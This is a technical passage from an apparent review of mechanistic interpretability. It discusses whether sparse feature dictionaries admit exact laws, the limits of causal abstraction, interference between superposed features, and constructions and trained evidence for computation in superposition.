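Whether the neurons can be removed depends on F. If the layer only multiplied by a matrix M, multiplying M by the encoder and decoder matrices once would give a fixed weight between each pair of latents. But an MLP applies ReLU between its matrix multiplications, and the ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. For example, the neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) outputs 1 when h₁ and h₂ are both 1, but 0 when one is 1 and the other is 0. No fixed weight from h₁ to the output describes this, because the effect of h₁ depends on h₂. An exact law needs a term for the pair, and it may also need terms for larger groups when many features feed the same neuron. Ten thousand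 features form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three.

If G exists and the values are discrete, we can always avoid the neurons' weights by writing G as a table. Requiring a law without neuron-level parameters therefore rules out little unless the law's form or size is also limited. A transcoder is an approximate law of one such limited form.

A transcoder's law can also have more weights than the MLP it describes. An MLP with 2,304 inputs, 2,304 outputs and 9,216 neurons has about 42 million weights, not counting offsets, while a transcoder with 16,384 latents for the same MLP has about 75 million. The transcoder can still give a short account of each input, because perhaps 100 latents are active and the rest drop out. That may be enough to explain why a network gave one particular answer, but explaining everything the network could do requires the whole law.

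Conditional entropy measures only whether the latents determine their successors. In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) object to information measures in general because relabeling the values one-to-one leaves these measures unchanged, so they cannot measure simplicity. Scrambling a closed set of latents with a reversible code leaves it closed, but the rule that maps the latents to their successors may become unreadable.

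### What a sparse list of latents can hold

A dictionary that represents an activation h of 2,304 numbers as 16,384 latents coarsens it only because most of the latents are zero. If at least 2,304 latents with independent encoder directions were active, one could solve for h exactly, and closure would hold automatically.

Suppose only 100 latents are active. Their values place 100 linear conditions on h. This leaves at least 2,204 independent directions in which h can change without affecting any latent, as long as the change is too small to switch another latent on. Closure holds at every possible activation only if none of these changes affects the next latents.

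The choice of which latents are active also carries information, but too little for 100 latents to reproduce an arbitrary activation. There are about 2⁸⁷⁵ ways to choose 100 latents from 16,384, so the choice carries about 875 bits. If each active value takes another 8 bits, the total is about 1,675 bits. An arbitrary activation of 2,304 numbers at the same precision takes 18,432 bits, eleven times as many.

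However, a network's activations are not arbitrary vectors. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000 contains at most about 360 bits, and the prompt determines everything the network computes from it. The counting argument therefore rules out closure over all possible vectors, but not over the activations that text produces. A sparse description could still be closed if those activations lie close to sums of 100 dictionary directions, or if the next layer's latents do not depend on what such sums leave out.

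The result also depends on the dictionary at the next layer, which makes it easy to game. If E′ returns the same value for every activation, closure is trivial. More generally, discarding part of z′ can never raise H(z′ | z), so a worse dictionary can look more closed. A low closure error therefore means little without some measure of what z′ retains. One safeguard is to test the whole chain of layers, with the network's actual output in place of the last set of latents. An intermediate dictionary is then penalized for discarding anything the output depends on.

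### Agreement under intervention

Like mutual information, H(z′ | z) depends on which states actually occur, so a value of zero on ordinary text doesn't cover unusual text, or activations that an experimenter has altered. Causal abstraction is a theory that builds altered states into the definition. It compares a network with an algorithm, each treated as a set of variables in which some depend on others. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give its general condition:

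τ(result of the network after intervention i) = result of the algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω does the same for interventions. As with closure, two routes must give the same result, but now they must do so for every intervention that ω covers.

In one example task, a network sees four objects and must answer yes if the first pair and the second pair both match or both don't, and no otherwise. A natural algorithm first computes whether objects 1 and 2 match, then whether 3 and 4 match, and finally whether those two results agree. For the input A, A, B, B, both pairs match, so the answer is yes. To test whether the network works this way, an experimenter runs it on A, C, B, B, copies the part of the activation that supposedly records the first comparison, and inserts it into the run on A, A, B, B. If the network follows the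 algorithm, its answer should change to no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm would under the same swap.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement does not by itself show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, requires a separate block of the network's variables for each variable in the algorithm. Earlier work described by Geiger and colleagues found no such blocks among the neurons of a network trained on the four-object task, but found them after rotating the activation space. Experimenters usually try only values that real inputs produce, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that this checks constructive abstraction on a restricted set of states.

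To test feature closure, a researcher starts with dictionaries and looks for a law. Causal abstraction reverses this order. The researcher proposes an algorithm as the law, then searches for a map that fits the network to it, and has a great deal of freedom in choosing that map.

### Any algorithm in any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, if the map between the two is unrestricted. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs give different activations at every layer, that each layer has some activation leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit in order. These conditions are mild, and Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved a version of the second, that different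 inputs give different activations, for trained transformers.

Roughly, the theorem works because each activation identifies its input, so a complicated enough map can assign each activation the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input. When an experimenter swaps in a value from another run, the map can send the resulting combination to an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The experimenter then credits the network with computation that the map performs.

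Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks a name after checking the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. A linear map came close only once the model was fully trained.

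A completely unrestricted encoder would make feature closure just as empty, since E could copy the whole activation and label it as features. Dictionaries avoid this if researchers fix E and E′ before testing the law. However, a powerful enough G could still memorise the recorded pairs of z and z′, so G, like an alignment map, needs a limited form and a test on new inputs.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition of implementing an algorithm. They think a strange map still gives real control over the network but does not necessarily explain it. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on untested inputs, and a map that does not reflect how the network itself works is unlikely to help with that. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply, because the learned map did poorly when the test sentences used names absent from the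 training sentences. Geiger and colleagues also describe the required maps as strikingly hard to find. That description fits one algorithm for the four-object task, on which accuracy stayed near 50 percent, but it does not fit the sentences about Juana and Kristi.

Another response is to allow only linear maps, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does, because a successful test establishes less when nonlinear maps are allowed. This rules out the lookup trick but not every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with one direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. Suppose the verb direction is at −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and the gender neuron is at −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman". An experimenter measures the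 activation along a line at 45 degrees to both, and copies that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man. Because the line mixes the two directions, the swap moves the verb direction from −1 to +2, and the verb becomes plural. Gender then appears to control the verb's number, although the gender neuron affects nothing in the model's normal operation.

The same paper reports false matches of this kind in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Matching an algorithm under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) draw the same conclusion from earlier work. Ruling out parasite features requires evidence that the model itself connects the two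 directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define when two directions operate independently in a deep network, and instead of a full definition they offer conditions they believe are generally sufficient.

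## Interference between features that share dimensions

Interference would complicate a feature-level description even if somebody knew every feature and its direction exactly. Take an activation h = Wf in which every feature direction has length 1. To read feature i, a later layer can take the dot product of h with that feature's direction:

w_i · h = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j

The first term is the feature's own value. The sum is the interference, in which every other active feature adds its value times its overlap with feature i, so strong features distort weak ones far more than the reverse. Suppose the directions for "French" and "dog" overlap by 0.1, and in some text "French" has value 2 and "dog" has value 0.5. The readout for "French" is 2.05, which is nearly right, but the readout for "dog" is 0.7, 40 percent too high.

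The Gram matrix, G = WᵀW, contains all the overlaps. Its entry in row i and column j is w_i · w_j, so its diagonal entries are all 1. The full list of readouts is Wᵀh = Gf. If the directions were all perpendicular, every off-diagonal entry would be zero and each readout would equal its feature's value. With more features than dimensions, some off-diagonal entries must be nonzero.

### How small the overlaps can be

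A classical bound, which Shi and colleagues apply to features, says how much overlap is unavoidable. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with d larger than m,

Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

The proof uses the eigenvalues of G. They add up to d, because the diagonal of G does, and at most m of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in an m-dimensional space. The squares of m numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least m(d/m)² = d²/m. That sum also equals the sum of the squared entries of G. Subtracting d for the diagonal shows that the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least d(d − m)/m.

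With 100,000 features in 2,000 dimensions, the bound means the average squared overlap is at least 0.00049. Randomly chosen directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, or 0.0005, so even a perfect arrangement would reduce the average by only 2 percent. Training can therefore change which features overlap much more than it can change their total overlap.

Interference accumulates across active features, even though a typical overlap is only about 0.022. If 50 features are active at value 1 and their directions are random, the interference at an inactive feature is a sum of 50 terms, each with variance 1/2,000, so the sum has variance 0.025 and a standard deviation of about 0.16. Suppose a later layer counts a feature as present when its readout exceeds 0.5. If the sum is roughly normal, about 80 of the 100,000 features would exceed this threshold by chance, more than the 50 that are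 active. With 4,000 dimensions instead of 2,000, the expected number would be less than one.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that this geometry partly explains why wider language models perform better. In their toy model, when a network represents all its features, its errors are proportional to the squared overlaps, so its loss falls as 1/m, where m is the network's width. Four families of open language models roughly follow the same relation. However, Liu and colleagues treat tokens as the features and study the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores, so their measurements are weaker evidence about features in the middle layers.

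### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues found that trained toy models can arrange five features in a regular pentagon. If each feature's direction has length 1, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.309, while features that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.809. Counting each pair twice, once for each feature, the squared overlaps add up to 7.5, the smallest total possible for five features in two dimensions.

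Let the readout be ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with every offset in b equal to −0.309. This offset cancels the interference that one active feature causes at its neighbours, and the ReLU removes the negative interference at the other two features. The outputs are as follows.

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at value 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
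| 1 and 2, each at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3, each at 1 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, at 0.618 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout identifies a single active feature correctly but shrinks its value, and a feature with a value of 0.3 would disappear. Trained networks partly compensate with larger weights. Directions about 1.2 times as long, with an offset of −0.447, would restore a value of 1 exactly, but weaker features would still come out too low.

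When features 1 and 3 are active together, the network recovers neither. Each lowers the other's readout by 0.809, to 0.191, and the offset pushes that below zero. Each also adds 0.309 to the readout of feature 2, which lies between them, so feature 2 appears in the output even though it is absent from the input. A law that ignored overlap would predict outputs 1 and 3, but ReLU(Gf + b) predicts the actual output exactly.

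Training can still produce features that share dimensions when such failures are rare. In one of the pentagons that Elhage and colleagues obtained, each feature was active on 5 percent of inputs. If the features are independent, about 90 percent of the inputs that activate any of them activate only one.

The last two rows of the table agree because their activations are identical. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. Shi and colleagues give a simpler example in which three directions at 120 degrees to one another add up to zero, so an input with all three features equally active has the same activation as an input with none. Feature values therefore cannot always be recovered from the activation, even though they determine it. An encoder biased toward sparse answers would report feature 2 in both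 of the table's cases. That would be wrong about the input whenever features 1 and 3 were the active ones, but it would not harm predictions, because the rest of the network receives the same activation in both cases.

The readouts can lose information that the activation keeps. If the activation starts at 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, it can move sideways by up to 0.12 without changing any of the five outputs. A neuron in the next layer that is sensitive to the sideways direction would still respond to that move. The true feature values before a layer can therefore determine those after it even when the readouts that estimate them do not.

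Reading a feature out along a direction other than its own can reduce the error. For uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance, Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout lowers the total squared error from at least d(d − m)/m to d − m, in units of that variance. In the pentagon without offset or ReLU, the error falls from 7.5 to 3. But the best readout there is just the ordinary one multiplied by 0.4, so it reduces the interference by underestimating the features.

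### Features that share a neuron

Interference also arises inside neurons, where it can affect even features with perpendicular directions. Because a neuron's nonlinearity acts on a sum, one feature can change the effect of another. In the neuron ReLU(f₁ − f₂), for example, feature 2 has no effect when feature 1 is absent, but cancels feature 1 when both are present. Such interactions can be useful. They let a neuron such as ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) detect when two on-or-off features are both present.

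Elhage and colleagues studied how features share neurons by training networks to output the absolute value of each input feature. Without sharing, this takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so a network with 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, networks with 100 features and 40 neurons learned to use the same neurons for multiple features.

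Elhage and colleagues traced how features shared neurons in one trained network. They illustrate the pattern with a neuron that computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and feeds output 1 with weight ½ and output 2 with weight 2. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is −1, the neuron's value is ½, so output 2 correctly receives 1, but output 1 receives a spurious ¼. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, output 1 correctly receives 1, but output 2 receives a spurious 4. A second neuron strongly lowers output 2 whenever x₁ is positive, and the final ReLU removes the negative result. Someone who looked only at the first neuron would conclude that feature 1 strongly drives output 2, which is the opposite of what the network does.

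Sharing dimensions between features can measurably reduce a network's accuracy. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) found that spreading a fixed number of nonzero weights over more neurons reduces interference and improves accuracy when superposition is high.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured how much latents share neurons in a small language model that writes simple stories. The latents came from a crosscoder, a dictionary with a single set of latents for several layers. For each neuron and token, the paper compared how much each latent contributed to the neuron's input. The largest contribution made up only 30 percent of the total on average, counting positive and negative contributions alike. In the model's second layer, keeping only the largest contribution at each neuron preserved 10 percent of the benefit of using all the latents, so a description that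 assigned each neuron to one latent at a time would miss most of what that layer does.

They then trained crosscoders with a penalty on every contribution except the largest. This raised the largest share from 30 to 60 percent with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and one of the penalised crosscoders preserved 63 percent of the benefit in the same test. The language model had not changed, so some of the interaction must come from how a dictionary divides up the activation. But stronger penalties made the reconstruction worse, and with one of them the full set of latents preserved the second layer's function only half as well.

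### The length of an exact law

The true feature values determine the next state despite interference. Overlap alone doesn't require the law to include neuron-level parameters, since the pentagon's rule contains only offsets and overlaps between features. Shared neurons are a bigger obstacle to leaving those parameters out, because an exact law has to reproduce how features combine within each neuron.

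Interference counts most strongly against closure on the last of the three questions, whether the law is short. For 100,000 features, the Gram matrix has about 5 billion distinct pairs, while the directions themselves, in 2,000 dimensions, take only 200 million numbers. Rebuilding the activation is therefore a much more compact way to compute the readouts than listing each feature's effect on every other. Leaving out the small overlaps would shorten the law, but 50 such overlaps together produced the standard deviation of 0.16. Similar accidental overlaps enter the virtual weights between layers, which are the direct linear effects of one feature on another.

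Another option is to replace the whole sum with random noise of the right size, so that the law needs one extra number instead of billions. A negative offset with a ReLU can remove much of this noise, but whether that still works over many layers is a separate question. However, treating interference as noise assumes that the overlaps are unrelated to which features occur together.

### Incidental and structural interference

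Several papers from 2026 challenge that assumption. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. Incidental interference occurs when unrelated features that rarely appear together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions to save space. Structural interference reflects a real relation between the features, as when a network places the days of the week in a common subspace because their order matters.

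Ivanov and colleagues illustrate structural interference with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. The Gram matrix has −½ for each pair among rock, paper and scissors, −1 for heads and tails, and 0 for each pair with one feature from each game. Ivanov and colleagues object that current methods return five separate vectors and discard this arrangement. Their alternative groups features by the eigenspaces of a matrix built from the weights, but recovering the complete geometry requires conditions that they have verified only in toy models.

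The overlaps alone cannot distinguish incidental from structural interference. Elhage and colleagues found the same triangles and opposite pairs in networks whose features were independent by construction. In the hand-sign example, the three signs overlap equally, so the Gram matrix can show that they belong together but not which sign beats which. Telling the two types of interference apart requires information about the data or about how the network uses the features.

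The statistics of the data influence which features overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten networks in each of several settings and compared how the same pairs of classes overlapped in different networks. With uncorrelated inputs, the overlap patterns of two networks had an average correlation of about 0.17. When correlations extended across all the inputs, the figure was between 0.80 and 0.92. In that case, the pattern came mostly from the data rather than the random starting weights.

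Overlap can help a readout. Suppose two features always have the same value, and a network stores both in one dimension with weight 0.707 each. When both features are 1, the stored value h is 1.414, and multiplying it by 0.707 gives a readout of 1 for each feature. Half of each readout comes from the feature itself and half from interference. Perpendicular directions of length 1 would also work, but would need a second dimension and twice the total squared weight. Sharing the dimension works here only because the features are correlated. If one were 1 and the other 0, both readouts would be 0.5.

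In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found this effect with realistic correlations. They trained networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia, then recover the lists through a ReLU. "December" contributed positively to the readout of "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled. The months lay on a circle in calendar order. Even a readout without a ReLU explained 98 percent of their variance, although no two months had perpendicular directions.

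The word "Beatles" is a more extreme case. The network could hardly recover it from a list containing only that word, but in real passages its output explained more than half of the word's variance. In 81 percent of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the readout. When similar words appeared without it, the negative offset and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. Constructive interference therefore works alongside filtering. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues could recover 522 of the most frequent words at a set accuracy with a linear readout, but they needed a nonlinear readout to recover another 4,073.

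For "Beatles", a law that kept the word's own contribution and replaced the rest with random noise would discard most of the signal. Random noise is a reasonable approximation for incidental overlaps, but a law that omits structural overlaps makes systematic errors. A law fitted to ordinary text can also fail when an experimenter changes one feature but not the features that usually occur with it, because the readout partly depends on those other features.

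Measuring interference in a trained dictionary therefore requires data on how its latents activate together, as well as the angles between their directions. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) multiply the overlap of two latents' decoder directions by how often both are active and by the average product of their values when both are active. They applied this measure to sparse autoencoders trained on a language model with 160 million parameters. In the autoencoders with separate encoder and decoder weights, positive and negative interactions together amounted to 40 to 50 percent of the squared size of the reconstruction, and most of the interaction was positive.

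The encoder can still distinguish latents that interact in this way. Pairs of latents that were often strongly active together tended to have overlapping decoder directions, but the encoder vector of one had almost no overlap with the decoder direction of the other. The autoencoder could therefore use the overlap to rebuild the activation without activating one latent in response to the other's direction. Costa and Tolooshams also caution that the sign of an interaction does not show whether it improves or harms the reconstruction or the network's behaviour.

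Structure can also exist without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. No pair of numbers appeared together more often than any other, but the network still arranged the numbers in circles because it computed with their sines and cosines. Keeping only the directions for these sines and cosines preserved 94 percent accuracy, and removing them reduced it to 3 percent. A law for that network can be written in terms of a few sines and cosines, which is much shorter than listing the overlaps between separate features for every number.

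## Computing with superposed features without accumulating error

Interference slightly distorts nearly every readout, but a law that ignores it could still be exact if the network removed the distortion before it affected anything. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build networks that do this. Their features are Boolean, either absent (0) or present (1), and the networks compute logical ANDs. The AND of two features is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Other logical rules are weighted sums of features and ANDs. For instance, "A or B" equals A + B − (A AND B).

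### Many ANDs from few neurons

One neuron, ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), computes the AND of two features, but 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so computing every AND this way takes 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues need far fewer by using each neuron for many pairs. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron fires when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features A and B, they average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

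Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each feature has a 10 percent chance of belonging to each neuron's subset. Any two features, A and B, then share about 100 neurons. Suppose also that four features are active. If A and B are both active, each shared neuron has a value of 1, plus 1 for every other active feature in its subset, so the average across the shared neurons is about 1.2. If A is active but B is not, the average is about 0.3. If neither is active, it is about 0.06. A threshold of 0.7 on the average therefore separates the first case from the other two, so 10,000 neurons can replace 499,500.

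The error here comes from other active features that share neurons with A and B. A wider layer can use a lower connection probability and still have enough neurons for every pair, so in the construction the error falls roughly as one over the square root of the width. For a fixed number of active features and a fixed tolerance, the width only has to grow as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. However, Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features this power is about 25 billion. The theorem describes how width scales, but it is a poor guide to the size of any practical network.

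### Errors from superposed inputs

So far each neuron has received the exact feature values. If the inputs are in superposition, the neuron instead receives readouts that include interference, so even inactive features contribute errors. In the example, each neuron reads about 100 features. If each readout is off by 0.05 with a random sign, the errors add up to about 0.5, half the size of the signal. Averaging over neurons does not remove all of this error, because ReLU keeps positive errors and discards many negative ones.

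Hänni and colleagues show that a single layer can tolerate this interference if its width grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. Multiple layers are harder to handle because each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so errors can grow exponentially with depth. If every layer doubled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would reach 0.64 after six layers, which is too large to distinguish a 0 from a 1.

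### Correction layers

Their solution is to follow each layer of ANDs with a layer that does no logic. It takes a noisy encoding of the Boolean features and returns a cleaner one, in three steps:

1. It reads every feature from the activation, errors included.
2. It writes the features in a new code. Each feature has its own random set of neurons, with a random sign on each, and adds +1 or −1 to those neurons when it is active.
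3. It rounds each neuron's total to the nearest integer between −2 and 2.

With perfect readouts, every total would be an integer, because it would be a sum of +1s and −1s. Rounding therefore removes any error smaller than 1/3. A total of 1.2 becomes 1, and a total of −0.25 becomes 0. ReLUs can do the rounding, because 3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3) is 0 when x is below 1/3 and 1 when x is above 2/3. Four steps of this kind cover the range from −2 to 2.

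The layer can fail if the errors at a neuron add up to more than 1/3, or if three or more active features write to the same neuron and push its true total out of range. The number of features that fit follows from the first condition. Let the width be m and the number of features d, with only a few active. A typical readout error is about 1/√m. Each feature writes to about √m neurons, so each neuron depends on about d/√m features. Because the signs are random, the errors at a neuron add up to about

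(1/√m) · √(d/√m) = √d / m^(3/4)

which is small only if d is well below m^(3/2). For a width of 2,000, m^(3/2) is about 89,000, and the condition that the error stay below 1/3 lowers the limit further.

After rounding, the error depends on the overlaps in the new code and no longer on the incoming error, so alternating the two kinds of layer keeps the error from growing with depth. According to the resulting theorem, a network with 2L layers can imitate a logical circuit with L layers of n gates each. Apart from logarithmic factors, the network's width grows as n^(2/3) times the square of the number of active features. The theorem holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs, and only if few features are active at each step of the circuit. Shi and colleagues note that the published argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

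Error correction requires a gap between the values that mean "absent" and those that mean "present". Suppose a feature counts as present whenever its readout is above zero. Then readouts of −0.0001 and 0.0001 should lead to different answers, but such a small change in the readout only slightly changes the output of a layer with fixed weights. Hänni and colleagues prove that without a gap, for some pairs of features, a later layer can read each feature correctly, but no MLP layer can compute their AND in a form that a simple threshold can read.

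Digital electronics depends on the same kind of gap. In a classic family of 5-volt logic chips, a gate outputs at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. The next gate treats anything below 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything above 2.0 volts as a 1, so up to 0.4 volts of noise on the wire doesn't change the bit. Each gate then outputs its own signal at the proper level. Engineers can therefore predict what a chip will compute from its logic alone.

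A network with correction layers has closure for the same reason. Many activations lie within rounding distance of the same set of active features, and all of them lead to activations that represent the same next set. The active features therefore determine the next set, and the law relating them consists of logical gates instead of neuron weights and is as short as the circuit. However, restoration can fail if too many features are active at once, because each neuron in the correction layer carries several features. In a chip, each wire carries one signal, so each gate restores its own signal independently.

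### How much width computation needs

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the unspecified constants with exact ones for a simpler problem, in which a separate unit reads each AND directly from a random superposed code. For 100,000 features with 50 active, its formulas give a required width of about 8,700 to 12,300 dimensions. The lowest figure applies if the units use the best possible thresholds and the chance of any error has to vanish. The highest applies if the thresholds lie midway between the ideal values and the average number of errors has to vanish. Requiring the average to vanish is stricter because errors cluster. One inactive feature with an unusually high readout can produce false ANDs with many active features at once.

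When there are very many features, errors almost never occur at widths slightly above the threshold, but at least one is almost certain slightly below it. A small reduction in width can therefore make an interference-free law go from exact to unreliable. These figures are numbers of dimensions in the stored vector, not numbers of neurons, because each AND has its own neuron.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how many neurons a network needs if its outputs also have to be in superposition. They proved a lower limit by counting the possible tasks. Suppose a network has to reorder d input features, and its weights determine the new order. There are d! possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(d!) bits, or roughly d log₂ d. For a million features this is about 18.5 million bits. A network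 with one square weight matrix and 8 bits per weight would have to be at least 1,500 neurons wide to hold them.

The same argument applies to networks that have to compute any chosen list of pairwise ANDs. The number of weights in a layer generally grows as the square of its width, so the width has to grow at least as fast as √(d′ log d′), where d′ is the number of outputs. This rate is the same even if the network can be wrong on a fixed fraction, below one half, of the relevant inputs. Storing features takes much less width, because the width needed grows only as the logarithm of their number if few are active. Squaring the number of features therefore roughly doubles the width needed to store them, while the width needed to compute them is roughly squared.

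Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit, with a width of about √d′ log d′ and a fixed number of layers. For features that appear in only a few ANDs, they give each AND its own random set of neurons, and both inputs write to that set. Features that appear in many ANDs need other methods. The network then restores exact values of 0 and 1 and encodes them again, so such networks can be chained without accumulating error.

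This construction assumes that at most two input features are active. Allowing v active features multiplies the width by about v·2^v and a logarithmic factor. For ten features, v·2^v is about 10,000. The lower limit on width also assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, because a deeper or more precise network can store the same information with a smaller width.

The lower limit applies to an architecture that can perform every task in the family, and a particular task may need much less width. Computing all pairwise ANDs of d features involves about d²/2 outputs, which would require a width of more than d if the limit applied. Hänni and colleagues do it with a width of roughly √d. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results are consistent because "all pairs" is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute.

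The counting argument also limits how short a feature-level law can be. A law that lists the two inputs of each AND takes about 2 log₂ d bits per output. If a network computes as many freely chosen ANDs as its weights allow, the list takes nearly as many bits as the weights. Exact correction therefore removes neurons from the law but doesn't guarantee that people could read it.

### Whether training finds such networks

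Both constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that the features of trained networks are Boolean and sparse enough for correction to work. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may use continuous features or features that are often active. They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable, so being able to read an AND from a trained network is weak evidence that the network uses it.

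Evidence from small trained networks is mixed. Adler and Shavit report that a later study found networks trained on ANDs using their method of routing two inputs to a shared set of neurons. But Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the all-pairs task and found dense circuits, unlike the sparse random connections of the theoretical designs.

The best-known example from a trained network turned out to be misleading. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Most inputs were zero, and the rest were random numbers between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix first embedded the inputs in 1,000 dimensions, along directions that were only nearly perpendicular. A residual connection carried this embedding past the neurons to the output, so the training target was x + ReLU(x).

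Without superposition, the obvious strategy is to use one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. The average squared error for an ignored input is 1/6 when the input is active, so the average over all 100 inputs is about 0.083. The trained network did better when few inputs were active, which suggested that its 50 neurons were computing more than 50 functions.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. Because the embedding directions overlapped slightly, the residual connection did not return x exactly. The neurons had to make up the difference, so their actual target was

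y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes a little of every other input into each output. When Bhagat and colleagues removed this term, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the mixing term also fell back to the simple strategy's error as soon as they continued its training without the term. In addition, the advantage grew with the size of the mixing term up to a point, and the neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that M amplified most.

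The mixing term makes the target more complicated but easier to fit, probably because it makes the target larger in some directions and smaller in others. A network with 50 neurons can then fit the half of the directions where the target is larger and lose little by neglecting the rest. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain the trained weights, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs. Still, the advantage disappears without M, which is strong evidence against the original interpretation.

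Removing the mixing term was not enough to produce computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons on the plain target ReLU(x), with two of the 100 inputs active on average. The network again learned only half of the functions when trained with the usual squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error.

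The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily than the square does. Suppose one network is off by 0.6 on half of the functions and exact on the rest, while another is off by 0.45 on all of them. The first has the lower average squared error, 0.18 against about 0.20, but the second has the lower average fourth power, 0.041 against 0.065. The error was spread evenly over the functions at every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8.

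They also worked out how the network does this. Each input strongly activates 5 to 7 neurons and slightly inhibits the others, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. The set of strongly activated neurons acts as a binary code for the input. When they moved the activation values that one input produced onto another input's neurons, the largest output switched to the one for the second input in every pair they tested.

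Given the code, three numbers describe the network well: one weight for neurons in an input's set, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. A network built from this description has 1.13 times the error of the trained one, whereas the strategy of learning 50 functions has 28 times. The particular choice of neurons hardly matters as long as the sets have small overlaps. A code designed that way gives a ratio of 1.12, while random codes without that precaution give about 1.9. We can therefore predict the typical size of the interference without knowing which neurons each input uses, although the exact error on a given input still depends on them.

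This is good evidence for computation in superposition in a trained network, but not for error correction. The network has a single layer, its inputs are continuous, and it never restores their values. It limits interference by shrinking its outputs, so an active input produces about 81 percent of the correct value and leaks less into the many outputs that should be zero. The evidence was also weaker when the inputs were in superposition. After an embedding compressed the 100 inputs into 50 dimensions, the spread of errors between functions, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose from 0.03 to 0.20, compared with about 1 for squared error in the original setup.

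### When a law can ignore interference

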